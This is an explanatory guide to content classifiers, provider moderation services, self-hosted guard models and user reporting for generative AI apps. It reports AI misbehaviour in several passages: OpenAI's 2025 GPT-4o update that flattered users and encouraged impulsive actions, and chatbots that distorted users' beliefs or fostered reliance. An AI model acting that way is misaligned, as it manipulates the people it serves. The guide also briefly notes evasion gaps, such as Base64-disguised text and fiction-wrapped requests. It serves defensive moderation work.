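# Content Safety Tools and User Reporting Channels for Generative AI Apps

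## What content classifiers and user reports do

Content safety tools for generative AI apps check what users send to an AI model and what the model produces, so that the app can block material its rules forbid. The most common kind is the content classifier, a model that scores text or images for one or more kinds of harm, such as threats, hateful language or encouragement of self-harm. A user reporting channel lets users tell the company behind the app that something is wrong with an output. Classifiers can run on every message, but they check only for harms that someone has defined in advance. Users can report any kind of problem, provided they notice it and care enough to report it.

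Three parties share the work. A provider trains a model and offers it to others; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest. A developer, who may be one person or a big company, builds an app on that model and writes the app's content policy, the rules on what it allows. The user types messages and sees the answers.

### The path of one message

Suppose a user asks a fitness app's chatbot for a week of meals at 600 calories a day. The message goes first to the developer's server, where a classifier can score the text and the developer's code can then pass it on or block it. According to Google, input classifiers typically filter out content the app isn't meant to handle, and they often target deliberate attempts to get around its policies. The developer can also restrict what users can enter before any classifier runs. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends limiting the length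 of prompts and, where the product allows it, replacing free typing with a menu of fixed choices.

If the message passes, the server sends it to the model, which the provider has trained to refuse certain requests. The provider may also run checks that the developer cannot adjust. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the ones added with GPT-5. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, may delay an answer while it looks more closely, and blocks the individual user in high-confidence cases. It currently has no way to lift these blocks. An app that keeps sending high-risk requests after a warning can lose access altogether, usually after seven days. OpenAI can single out one abusive user instead of the whole app only if the developer attaches a safety identifier, a stable, hashed label for that user, to each request. OpenAI recommends this but does not require it. The user-level blocks currently cover suspicious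 activity in biology and chemistry, so they would not apply to a request about a crash diet.

The model's answer then comes back to the developer's server, where the developer can run an output check before the user sees anything. This second check is useful because judging a response is a different task from judging a prompt. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. Some providers will return safety scores along with the answer, which saves the developer a separate request, but OpenAI warns that the model still generates its text as usual in that case. The developer has to read the scores and decide whether to show the text. When the app blocks an answer, it needs to show something else, generally a stock apology.

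The report button comes last, and it depends on a user choosing to press it. The developer controls nearly everything else, including whether the button exists, where the reports go and who reads them. OpenAI tells developers to offer an easily available way to report problems and to have a human monitor it. A complaint made inside the fitness app goes to the two people who run the app, and the provider learns of the complaint only if they pass it on.

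One reason developers need content classifiers and user reports is that models do not always refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.933 on tests of disallowed content for messages expressing an intent to self-harm, 0.791 for threatening hate and 0.706 for threatening harassment, where higher is better. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, and the model is now several generations old. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles challenging requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including cases where the danger lies in the wider context. The overview does not give a rate, so a developer cannot work out from it how many unsafe answers remain.

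The provider trains one model for everybody, so better training would not close the gap. The provider cannot know that one fitness app wants no diets below a certain number of calories, or that a games forum wants to catch posts about cheating. Developers are responsible for setting and enforcing those rules. Logged scores also let a developer see that the same account has made the same kind of request forty times this week and take action on the account, whereas a refusal only ends one exchange.

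### Scores, flags and thresholds

OpenAI's moderation service is a fairly typical content classifier. It covers 13 categories, including harassment, hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and instructions for illicit acts, and several have a more severe subcategory. For each category, it returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag. It also returns one overall flag for the whole message. In OpenAI's example, a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

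The score measures confidence that the content belongs in the category, not how bad the content is, so a mild but unmistakable insult can score higher than a veiled death threat. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says that OpenAI calibrated the scores to reflect the likelihood of a match.

For a score to have any effect, the developer must choose a threshold above which the app acts, and what the app then does. The fitness app might show a helpline number when the self-harm score passes 0.3 and withhold the answer when it passes 0.7. An app can also log the message, send it to a person for review or restrict the account. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic blocking decisions, since even a proper refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. The company also plans to keep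 upgrading the underlying model, so developers may need to adjust their thresholds later.

At any threshold, a classifier can miss violations or flag acceptable messages, and a developer needs a way to count both mistakes. As an example, a hypothetical classifier checks the same 100 messages at three thresholds. Ten of the messages violate the app's policy and 90 are acceptable.

| Threshold | Violating messages flagged (of 10) | Acceptable messages flagged (of 90) | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
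|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 83% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 80% | 67% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 20 | 100% | 33% | 22% |

Recall is the share of violating content that the classifier flags. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 8 of the 10 violating messages, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged content that violates the policy. The classifier flags 12 messages at this threshold, and 8 of them are violations, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable content that the classifier wrongly flags, here 4 of 90 messages. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches every violation but also flags 20 acceptable messages.

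Researchers often want one number that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. They usually use AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. A perfect classifier gets 1. One that guessed at random would get about 0.1 on these 100 messages, because 10% of them are violations, so an AUPRC of 0.5 on a rare category is well above chance. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. An early version rated the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful with high confidence. The team added 69,000 synthetic examples, partly to train the classifier not to treat the mere mention of a group as an attack on it, and AUPRC on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

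Plain accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier gets right, is a poor guide. A program that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate on the messages in the table. In real traffic the illusion is much stronger, since Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. A classifier that ignored self-harm completely would be right 99.96% of the time. (The same rarity drags precision well below the figures in the table.)

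### What reports add

A classifier can only detect what its makers or the developer thought to describe. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's release process had no test for this behavior, and the results of its other tests looked good. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear, and on Monday OpenAI began to withdraw the update. The company found the fault by monitoring real use after its pre-release checks had missed it, though the case does not prove that user reports alone would have caught it.

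*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) examined complaints on Reddit and found users worried about chatbots that induced delusions, fostered addiction, gave unsupervised psychological support, went off topic or blamed users for the model's own limitations. None of these is among the 13 categories of OpenAI's moderation service. Such harms sometimes become categories later. By October 2025, for example, OpenAI was scoring its own models on "emotional reliance" and "mental health". Until then, a free-text complaint may be the only way a small developer hears about them.

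Reports can also provide context that a classifier lacks. Markov and colleagues point out that "I will kill you" counts as violence under their categories but may be acceptable in a story. In the fitness app, harmful content can look harmless. A 600-calorie meal plan contains no violent or hateful words, so a classifier that sees only the plan could easily pass it. The user's sister, who knows that the user is recovering from an eating disorder, would immediately see the problem.

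How much of that knowledge reaches the developer depends on what the form asks. In tests of a structured reporting tool, *WeAudit* (2025) had users explain why an output was harmful and to whom. Several of the AI practitioners who read the reports said these answers helped them understand the harm, and 31 of 45 users said the structure helped them describe the harm. Other people who checked the reports could understand the reporter's reasoning about 80% of the time on average.

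### What reports miss

Some harms go unreported because an app has no reporting channel or because users don't recognize the one it has. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no feedback mechanism at all. When they tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, some of those given a serious problem to report ignored the thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons at first because they thought the icons were for voting. Better design can fix these problems, but it can do much less to get reports from people who don't know that anything is wrong.

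In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 accounts of mental health harm collected by a support group, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognized their beliefs as a symptom, was reported 37.9 percentage points more often in the second-hand accounts. One explanation is that people experiencing a delusion don't report it. The researchers also raise the possibility that families write in about the more severe cases. The sample was self-selected and nobody verified the accounts, so the study cannot establish which explanation is correct. Either way, a reporting channel open only to the person in the chat would have missed nearly half of these accounts.

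Other users notice and do not mind, or are pleased. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Conversations that risked distorting the user's picture of reality, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI, got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user had visibly come to believe something false. Ratings fell below average where users had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its judgments, which the researchers attributed to the regret that such conversations often contained. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Still, if users found these conversations objectionable, some ought to have given a thumbs down. Similarly, the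 few users who tried OpenAI's flattering update before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI believes that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably made the flattery worse.

User reports are also unlikely to catch harmful output that the user wanted. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a threatening message to a former partner has no reason to report the app for writing it, and the recipient may never learn which app it came from. In these cases developers have to rely on the classifier and the model's own refusals. They should also not treat a low number of reports as evidence of little harm.

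### How the tools developed

The first widely used classifiers of this kind were built for comment sections. A team at Google released Perspective API in 2017 to score comments for toxicity, and OODA Loop reports that *The New York Times* adopted it that year to open most of its articles to comments. By 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, will end the service after December 31, 2026, citing lower demand for a standalone tool in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. OpenAI brought the idea to generative AI in August 2022, when Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *New and improved content moderation tooling*, announced a free moderation endpoint for content generated through the company's own API. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, an early guard model (a language model with downloadable weights, trained to judge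 whether prompts or responses are safe). Inan and colleagues built it because existing services enforced a fixed policy and did not distinguish users' messages from chatbots' answers. Developers could change Llama Guard's categories by editing the list in its input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented models that reason from any written policy the developer supplies. A traditional classifier learns a policy indirectly from thousands of labeled examples, so changing the rules requires retraining, whereas with the newer models the developer edits the policy text. The newer models are slower and cost more to run, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them. OpenAI uses both in its own products, with small, fast classifiers selecting content for closer review.

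## Moderation services and built-in filters from model providers

Developers who don't want to train or run a classifier can use one hosted by a provider. A moderation service, such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint, scores any content the developer sends it, including text from other companies' models. A built-in filter, such as Gemini's safety settings, checks prompts and answers inside the provider's own generation service and returns an error when it blocks something. An app that runs on Claude therefore can't use Gemini's settings. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Model Armor can serve as either type of tool, and both work with other companies' models.

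### OpenAI's 13 categories

OpenAI publishes the longest list of harm categories of any of these providers. Its "harassment" category covers harassing language towards anyone. "Hate" applies only when the target is a group defined by race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability or caste. Abuse of any other group, such as chess players in OpenAI's example, counts as harassment. Both categories have a "threatening" version for content that includes violence or serious harm. "Illicit" covers advice on committing illicit acts, such as how to shoplift, and "illicit/violent" covers such advice when it also refers to violence or getting a weapon.

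Self-harm has three categories. The general one covers content that promotes or depicts suicide, cutting or eating disorders. "Self-harm/intent" applies when the speaker is harming themselves or means to, and "self-harm/instructions" applies when the text encourages self-harm or explains how to do it. An app should give a helpline number to a user who expresses intent, and block any answer that contains instructions.

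"Sexual" covers material meant to arouse and the promotion of sexual services, but not sex education or wellness. "Sexual/minors" covers sexual content that includes anyone under 18. The last two categories are "violence", for depictions of death, violence or injury, and "violence/graphic", for those in graphic detail.

Only six of the 13 categories work on images: the three for self-harm, the two for violence, and "sexual". Harassment, hate, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors are text-only. If a developer sends an image with no text, the service returns 0 for these seven categories, so even a racist cartoon gets a hate score of 0. The response includes a field listing the input types that each score applies to. An app that logs scores should log this field too, because otherwise nobody can later tell whether a 0 means that the image was clean or that it wasn't checked. For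 suspected CSAM, OpenAI has a separate image classifier, open only to approved organizations. The moderation service does not classify audio, so a voice app has to transcribe the speech first and send the text, which loses the speaker's tone.

OpenAI's list has no category for many things an app might forbid, including personal information, attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules, medical or legal advice, false statements and copied text. A developer who blocks everything the service flags is therefore enforcing OpenAI's definition of harm, which may only partly match the app's own policy.

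A classifier can also miss content that belongs in one of its categories. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so the user wants help with misleading accounts. That seems to count as illicit advice, but a classifier that doesn't recognize the term won't flag it. The paper's model, trained partly on financial, medical and legal material, beat a leading general guard model by up to 8.9% at judging such prompts. GPT-4o wrote the specialist prompts, so the result doesn't show how often real users make such requests.

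### How the other providers divide up harm

Microsoft uses four broad harm categories: hate and fairness, sexual, violence, and self-harm. Hate and fairness includes bullying and remarks about body size, and self-harm includes eating disorders. Illegal acts that involve no violence don't clearly fit any category. The standalone service, Azure AI Content Safety, adds separate tools for other problems, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* One detects attempts to attack the model through its prompt, another looks for known text such as song lyrics, and a third checks an answer against source material that the developer supplies. Microsoft now markets these tools under the name Foundry Safety.

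Mistral AI, a French provider, covers several subjects that OpenAI's list omits. Its *Moderation & Guardrailing* lists 11 categories: sexual content, hate and discrimination, violence and threats, dangerous behavior, crime, self-harm, health, financial advice, law, personal information and jailbreaking (manipulating a model into breaking its safety rules). As defined, the health, financial and law categories flag detailed or tailored advice even when it is good. That would suit a shopping assistant that should avoid medical topics, but a pharmacy's chatbot would have to turn off the health category.

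Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails has filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. Developers can also define topics for it to refuse. Unlike with the filters, the developer supplies the rule and Amazon supplies the classifier. Azure AI Content Safety has a similar feature in preview, called custom categories, which developers can train with their own examples.

Google offers two sets of filters. The Gemini API's adjustable filters, described in Google's *Safety settings*, cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Model Armor, a separate product, can also screen for violence, sexually suggestive content, malicious links and sensitive data such as credit card numbers, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. Neither list has a self-harm category. Some self-harm content may count as dangerous content,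 which Google defines for Gemini as content that promotes or enables dangerous activities, but a developer can't rely on that label to decide when to show a helpline number.

Anthropic says the least about its filters. According to its *API Safeguards Tools*, it offers developers free additional filters that detect potentially harmful prompts in real time, but developers have to write to the company to get them. The guidance lists no categories, scores or thresholds, so developers can't compare the filters with a policy in advance. Most of the guidance covers measures developers can take themselves, such as giving each user a hashed ID, restricting users to a limited set of prompts, suspending repeat offenders, or having Claude flag harmful prompts for human review. Anthropic also runs its own detection models, which may block a response. According to *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company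 can temporarily make these models more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules, and it warns that these features are not failsafe.

Meta's Llama Guard belongs with the guard models, since developers download it and run it themselves.

### Probability and severity

On the Gemini API, a "high" rating means that content is very likely to be unsafe, while on Azure it means that the content is very harmful. OpenAI's scores also measure likelihood, and Mistral AI, AWS and Model Armor rate likelihood or confidence. Gemini's filters on Google Cloud, Google's platform for business customers, score probability and severity separately. In an example in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, a blocked answer scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content but only 0.43 for its severity.

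A severity scale suits an app that tolerates mild material, but the provider decides what counts as mild. Microsoft rates "seeking or providing instructions for drastic and unhealthy weight loss" as low severity, and by default the filter on Azure's hosted models blocks only content rated medium or higher. If the fitness app ran there, its 600-calorie meal plan could pass even when the classifier identified it correctly. A developer can lower the self-harm threshold for that app.

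Filter settings are easy to misread because Bedrock and Azure use "low" and "high" in opposite senses. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a filter strength of "low" blocks only content classified as harmful with high confidence, while "high" also blocks content classified as harmful with medium or low confidence. On Azure, the setting is the lowest severity that gets flagged, so "low" is the strictest choice and "high" the loosest. A developer who copied "high" from a Bedrock configuration to an Azure one would therefore get the weakest filter instead of the strictest. One table in Microsoft's documentation wrongly labels "low" the least restrictive setting and "high" the most restrictive, next to descriptions that show the opposite.

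### Defaults, limits and prices

Default protection varies widely between platforms. On the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, filters for all four harm categories run on prompts and answers by default, and a jailbreak check runs on prompts. On the Gemini API, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models, because Google considers the models safe enough for most uses without them. Google still blocks some material regardless of settings, including child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to its *Understand and configure safety settings*. On Google Cloud, switching a filter off also removes its scores from the response, so the developer can't later check what the filter would have caught.

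Bedrock applies a guardrail when the developer's request refers to one. The console defaults are medium strength for the five harm categories and high for prompt attacks, according to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, a page from Turbot, which sells cloud management tools. Developers can set a guardrail to block what it detects or only record it, with separate settings for prompts and responses. Model Armor has the same two modes. Mistral AI lets developers attach a guardrail to a generation request, so they don't have to write their own threshold logic. This guardrail checks only the prompt, so checking responses requires a separate call to the moderation service.

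Model Armor evaluates each prompt and response separately, so it can miss harms that depend on earlier messages. "Now make it nastier" is harmless by itself but may be bullying if the previous message named a classmate. Mistral AI's service has an endpoint for conversations, and Mistral AI trained the original version to evaluate the last message in the context of earlier ones. Model Armor also doesn't decode text disguised in formats such as Base64, and it can't screen an image and text together when developers send content to it directly.

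Language coverage also limits these filters. Microsoft has trained and tested its main harm classifiers in eight languages (Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish) and warns that quality may vary in others. Bedrock's Standard tier supports up to 60 languages, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), and is also meant to handle typing errors better. A filter may not be equally accurate in every language it supports.

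Price is unlikely to determine which service a small app's developer chooses. OpenAI's endpoint is free, with rate limits that depend on the developer's usage tier. Model Armor is free for the first 2 million tokens a month and then costs $0.10 per million, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor*. (A token is a short unit of text, often part of a word.) Screening 100,000 exchanges a month, at 1,000 tokens each for prompt and answer combined, would cost $9.80. Microsoft offers 5,000 free text records a month, each holding up to 1,000 characters. An answer of 2,500 characters uses three records, so the allowance covers about 1,660 such answers.

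AWS charges separately for each type of check, so an app that uses both content filters and denied topics is billed for each. In December 2024, AWS cut the price of content filters to $0.15 per 1,000 text units, its billing measure for text, and set the same price for denied topics (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). Prices also vary by region. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists about €0.26 for each of the two checks in its European Sovereign Cloud.

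| Tool | Harm categories | Inputs | Output | Default | Price | Limits to know about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 13, covering harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence | Text, images | Score from 0 to 1 and a flag per category | Returns results; the developer decides what to block | Free | 7 categories ignore images; no audio; images up to 20 MB |
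| Azure AI Content Safety | Hate and fairness, sexual, violence, self-harm | Text, images | Severity: safe, low, medium or high | Blocks from medium on hosted OpenAI models | 5,000 text records and 5,000 images a month free, then pay per use | 10,000 characters per text; images up to 4 MB |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct, prompt attacks; topics the developer defines | Text, images | Confidence: none, low, medium or high; block or record | Medium for five harms, high for prompt attacks | $0.15 per 1,000 text units for each check (December 2024) | Works only on requests that refer to a guardrail |
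| Gemini API safety settings | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous, jailbreak | Prompts to Gemini and its answers | Block, based on probability | Off since Gemini 2.5; core protections always on | Part of the Gemini API | Gemini only; no category named self-harm |
| Model Armor | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit or suggestive, dangerous, violence, CSAM; also prompt attacks and sensitive data | Text, documents, images | Confidence level; record or block | CSAM filter always on; the developer sets the rest | 2 million tokens a month free, then $0.10 per million | No conversation history; no audio or video; images up to 4 MB |
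| Mistral AI moderation | 11, including health, financial, law, personal information and jailbreaking | Text | Score from 0 to 1; guardrails can block | Thresholds from Mistral AI's own test set | None listed in its guide | Guardrails check prompts only |
| Anthropic's additional filters | None listed in its guidance | Prompts | Real-time detection and action | Available on request | Free | No published scores or thresholds |

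### Matching a policy to the categories

The best way to check whether a service fits an app is to list the app's rules and look for a category that covers each one. Suppose a small company runs a homework-help app for pupils aged 11 to 16 and has a content policy with ten rules. It is choosing between OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Azure AI Content Safety, which has four harm categories.

| The app's rule | OpenAI category | Azure category |
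|---|---|---|
| No bullying or threats | Harassment, harassment/threatening | Hate and fairness; violence |
| No hateful content | Hate, hate/threatening | Hate and fairness |
| No sexual content beyond sex education | Sexual, sexual/minors | Sexual |
| No encouragement of self-harm or eating disorders | All three self-harm categories | Self-harm |
| No gory pictures | Violence/graphic | Violence |
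| No help with crime, including shoplifting | Illicit, illicit/violent | Violence, for violent crime only |
| No finished essays for pupils to hand in as their own | None | None |
| No asking pupils for their address or school | None | None |
| No wrong answers in science or history | None | None |
| No conversations unrelated to schoolwork | None | None |

OpenAI covers six of the rules, and Azure covers five and part of a sixth. Neither has a category for the last four, which are specific to a homework app.

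Other tools can fill some of these gaps. Mistral AI's personal information category flags requests for names, addresses and phone numbers, so the company could run it on the chatbot's answers. The company would need to test it on ordinary history answers first, because those are full of people's names. Model Armor's basic setting for sensitive data would help less with details such as a child's school, because it mainly detects financial details, US social security numbers and Google Cloud credentials. For wrong answers, Microsoft's groundedness check can compare an answer with a textbook passage that the developer supplies. The check is still in preview, works only in English, and can't help when the passage doesn't cover the question.

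The rule on finished essays is the hardest to automate. The company could train a custom category on Azure or define a denied topic on Bedrock, but a request for 500 words on Lady Macbeth's guilt looks the same whether the pupil wants to study a model answer or hand it in. Azure's trainable custom categories accept only 1,000 characters at a time, much less than a typical essay, so the company would have to check the request instead of the answer or split the answer into pieces. It may work better to change the app, for instance by having the chatbot comment on a pupil's draft instead of writing the essay.

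The rules that do have a category also need checking, because a category can cover too much. Microsoft lists education and history among the contexts in which terms related to violence are safe, but it also places "historical references to genocide and the Holocaust without endorsement or glorification" at medium severity. At its default threshold, Azure might block a good answer when pupils ask about the Holocaust. The definition for images is less ambiguous, since Microsoft rates pictures of genocide "in historical, educational settings" as medium.

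The company could raise the violence threshold to high, which would let the history answer through. But Microsoft also rates instructions for a violent act against a person as medium, so the change would let those through too. OpenAI's definition of violence makes no exception for education either, although its exact scores give the developer more thresholds to choose from. The company should run a few dozen real history questions through both services before picking one.

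### When a service changes or closes

A hosted classifier can change while the app's code stays the same. AWS updates guardrails automatically and advises customers to keep testing them. In 2024 OpenAI promised much more consistent scores across its future moderation models, but it still warns that thresholds may need adjusting. If the fitness app withholds answers that score above 0.7, and an upgraded model gives a previously withheld answer 0.65, the app will start showing that answer without logging an error.

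Providers also change their categories. In *Mistral Moderation 2411*, Mistral AI tells users of that model to move to its successor, which splits "dangerous and criminal content" into two categories. Developers have to update their guardrail configurations, and anyone who had tuned a threshold for the old category needs two new ones. Microsoft's policy is to deprecate a general release of its API 90 days after a compatible replacement comes out, which is a short time for a small team with other work.

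Google Cloud ties Gemini's adjustable filters to the model version and doesn't update them after the model is released. A developer's thresholds therefore block the same content until the app moves to a new model. The drawback is that an old filter won't be updated to recognize new slang.

Moving to a new model can also change the default filter settings. In 2024 Google set every Gemini filter to "block some" unless the developer chose otherwise. A developer who relied on that default and later switched to Gemini 2.5 would have lost the filtering without removing any setting. Google Cloud's documentation lists the default as "off" in one place and medium in another. Developers can avoid the problem by including every threshold in the request, even when it matches the current default.

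The most drastic change is the closure of Perspective API after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw will not offer users direct migration support, and it stopped considering requests for access or larger quotas in February. In October 2025, Google was recommending Perspective to developers as one of two ready-made classifiers, and a year later its page on Gemini's safety settings still linked to it. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one user wrote that they had basically no other tool for detecting toxicity. Others suggested switching to a general language model.

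*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026), a review of 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective, reports that Jigsaw had already retrained the model without giving users a changelog or a way to stay on an older version. In one experiment the review cites, other researchers rescored a public set of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labeled toxic by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark, although neither the prompts nor the language models had changed. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain, as the review acknowledges, because slurs and coded language evolve, but users couldn't tell when it had happened.

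Developers can notice such shifts by keeping a fixed set of messages from their own app, each with a human judgment and the service's score, and rescoring the set every month. They can also choose a replacement more easily by running the new service on the same set and comparing the results. This is now urgent for apps that still use Perspective, because after December 31 developers will have no way to get its scores for their own users' messages. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but these come from research datasets.

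## Guard models that developers run themselves

Developers who run their own classifier don't depend on a company to keep it unchanged or available. For a generative AI app, the usual choice is a guard model such as Meta's Llama Guard. The developer downloads its weights (the numbers that training produced) and runs it on an owned or rented graphics processor (GPU).

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

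The developer's code first puts the message into a template. A typical template contains an instruction to look for unsafe content, a list of harm categories with definitions, the conversation, and a request for a verdict on the last message. Llama Guard then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories that apply. To check the chatbot's answer instead of the user's prompt, the developer changes the template to ask about the answer.

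Developers can get a score to set a threshold on even when a guard model gives a one-word verdict, because a language model calculates a probability for every word it could write next and the developer's code can read those probabilities. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.62 and "safe" 0.31, with the rest spread over other words, dividing 0.62 by the sum of the two gives a score of 0.67. Mistral AI's guard model Shieldstral answers yes or no, and *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* tells developers to calculate a score in the same way. Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a model that takes its score from the first word and writes an explanation only on request, so a moderator can get reasons for one difficult case without delaying every other message.

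These scores are less useful when a model reasons at length before its verdict. The reasoning has probably already settled the answer, so the probability of "unsafe" tends to be close to 0 or 1, and moving the threshold changes few verdicts. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their classifier of the same name with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose reasoning model. On harmful requests the two had almost the same F1, a measure that combines precision and recall (88.8% and 88.5%). When each could flag no more than 5% of the safe requests, Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The benchmark and the policy were the researchers' own, and they had trained Iris Content Guard on that policy, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

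### Small classifiers that answer in one pass

Most guard models write their verdict one token at a time, even though the developer only needs a label. An encoder, an older and usually smaller type of language model, processes the whole text at once and writes nothing. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, built a guard model from an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. (Model names shorten a billion to "B", so an 8B model has 8 billion.)

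GLiGuard's input is a list of tasks and their possible labels, followed by the message. Each label has a special marker in front of it. The encoder processes the labels and message together, so its output at each marker depends on both. A small network then turns the output for each label into a score. GLiGuard can check in a single pass whether the prompt or response is safe, whether the chatbot refused, which of 14 harm categories apply, and which of 11 jailbreak strategies the user tried.

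Zaratiana and colleagues timed GLiGuard against larger guard models on one data-center GPU and compared their accuracy on nine public benchmarks, five for prompts and four for responses.

| Model | Size | Delay, 64 tokens | Delay, 1,024 tokens | Average F1, prompts | Average F1, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3B | 26 ms | 73 ms | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 426 ms | 486 ms | 88.7 | 84.1 |
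| ShieldGemma | 27B | 85 ms | 314 ms | 69.6 | 66.5 |

ShieldGemma is more than three times the size of Qwen3Guard but much faster, because it writes only "yes" or "no". Much of GLiGuard's speed advantage over Qwen3Guard therefore seems to come from not writing text, in addition to its small size. The test may also have understated the larger models' speed, because they ran on a general-purpose software library instead of a server built for speed. A 4B version of Qwen3Guard handled about 2.3 messages a second whether it received one at a time or 16 together, which suggests that the setup gained nothing from batching. A well-tuned server would probably narrow the gap.

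GLiGuard's mistakes would worry the developer of the fitness app. It flagged "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation and a question about family gatherings as hate, but it classified as safe a request for a blog post giving three reasons why anorexia is a healthy lifestyle. It also missed harmful requests wrapped in long fictional stories. Some of its other apparent errors came from doubtful benchmark labels, such as a "safe" label on "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?"

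Like an encoder, a language model can be made to classify content without writing a verdict. Ovalle and colleagues found that the middle layers of a 32-layer language model predicted violations better than the last ones, so they kept the first 18 layers and replaced the part that writes text with one that returns 14 category scores. The resulting model still needs a GPU with 80 GB of memory, so it is better suited to a company with many logs to check than to a small app.

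### The main families

Guard models differ in whether the developer can change the harm categories. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, argue that no fixed list can suit every product, since a subject like dating is acceptable in an app for adults but inappropriate in one for under-18s. Their model, Roblox Guard 1.0, takes its categories from the developer's instructions. Roblox's own policy has 25 categories, including soliciting donations and directing users off the platform, which general-purpose lists tend to leave out.

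Developers can replace the built-in categories of Llama Guard 4 with new names and definitions in the template. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) explains how. The model's training covered Meta's categories, so developers should test new ones carefully. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes both Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as having fixed categories, which is too strong for Llama Guard. NVIDIA added support for custom policies in Nemotron 3.5, according to LabIndex's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*.

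The table also includes CoPE, a policy-reading model from the company Zentropi. Some of the sizes come from *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 18 guard models.

| Family | Maker | Sizes | Year | Can the developer define new categories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | 1B to 12B | From 2023 | Yes, by replacing the list in the template |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2B to 27B | 2024 | No, according to OpenAI's guide |
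| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6B to 8B | 2025 | No, but it has strict and loose modes |
| Nemotron | NVIDIA | 8B for an earlier model | 3.5 in 2026 | Yes, from version 3.5 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | Roblox | 8B | 2025 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20B, 120B | 2025 | Yes, with a written policy |
| CoPE | Zentropi | 9B | 2025 | Yes, with a written policy |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba | 0.6B, 8B | 2026 | Yes, on the 8B model |
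| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | 3B | 2026 | Yes, with a written policy |
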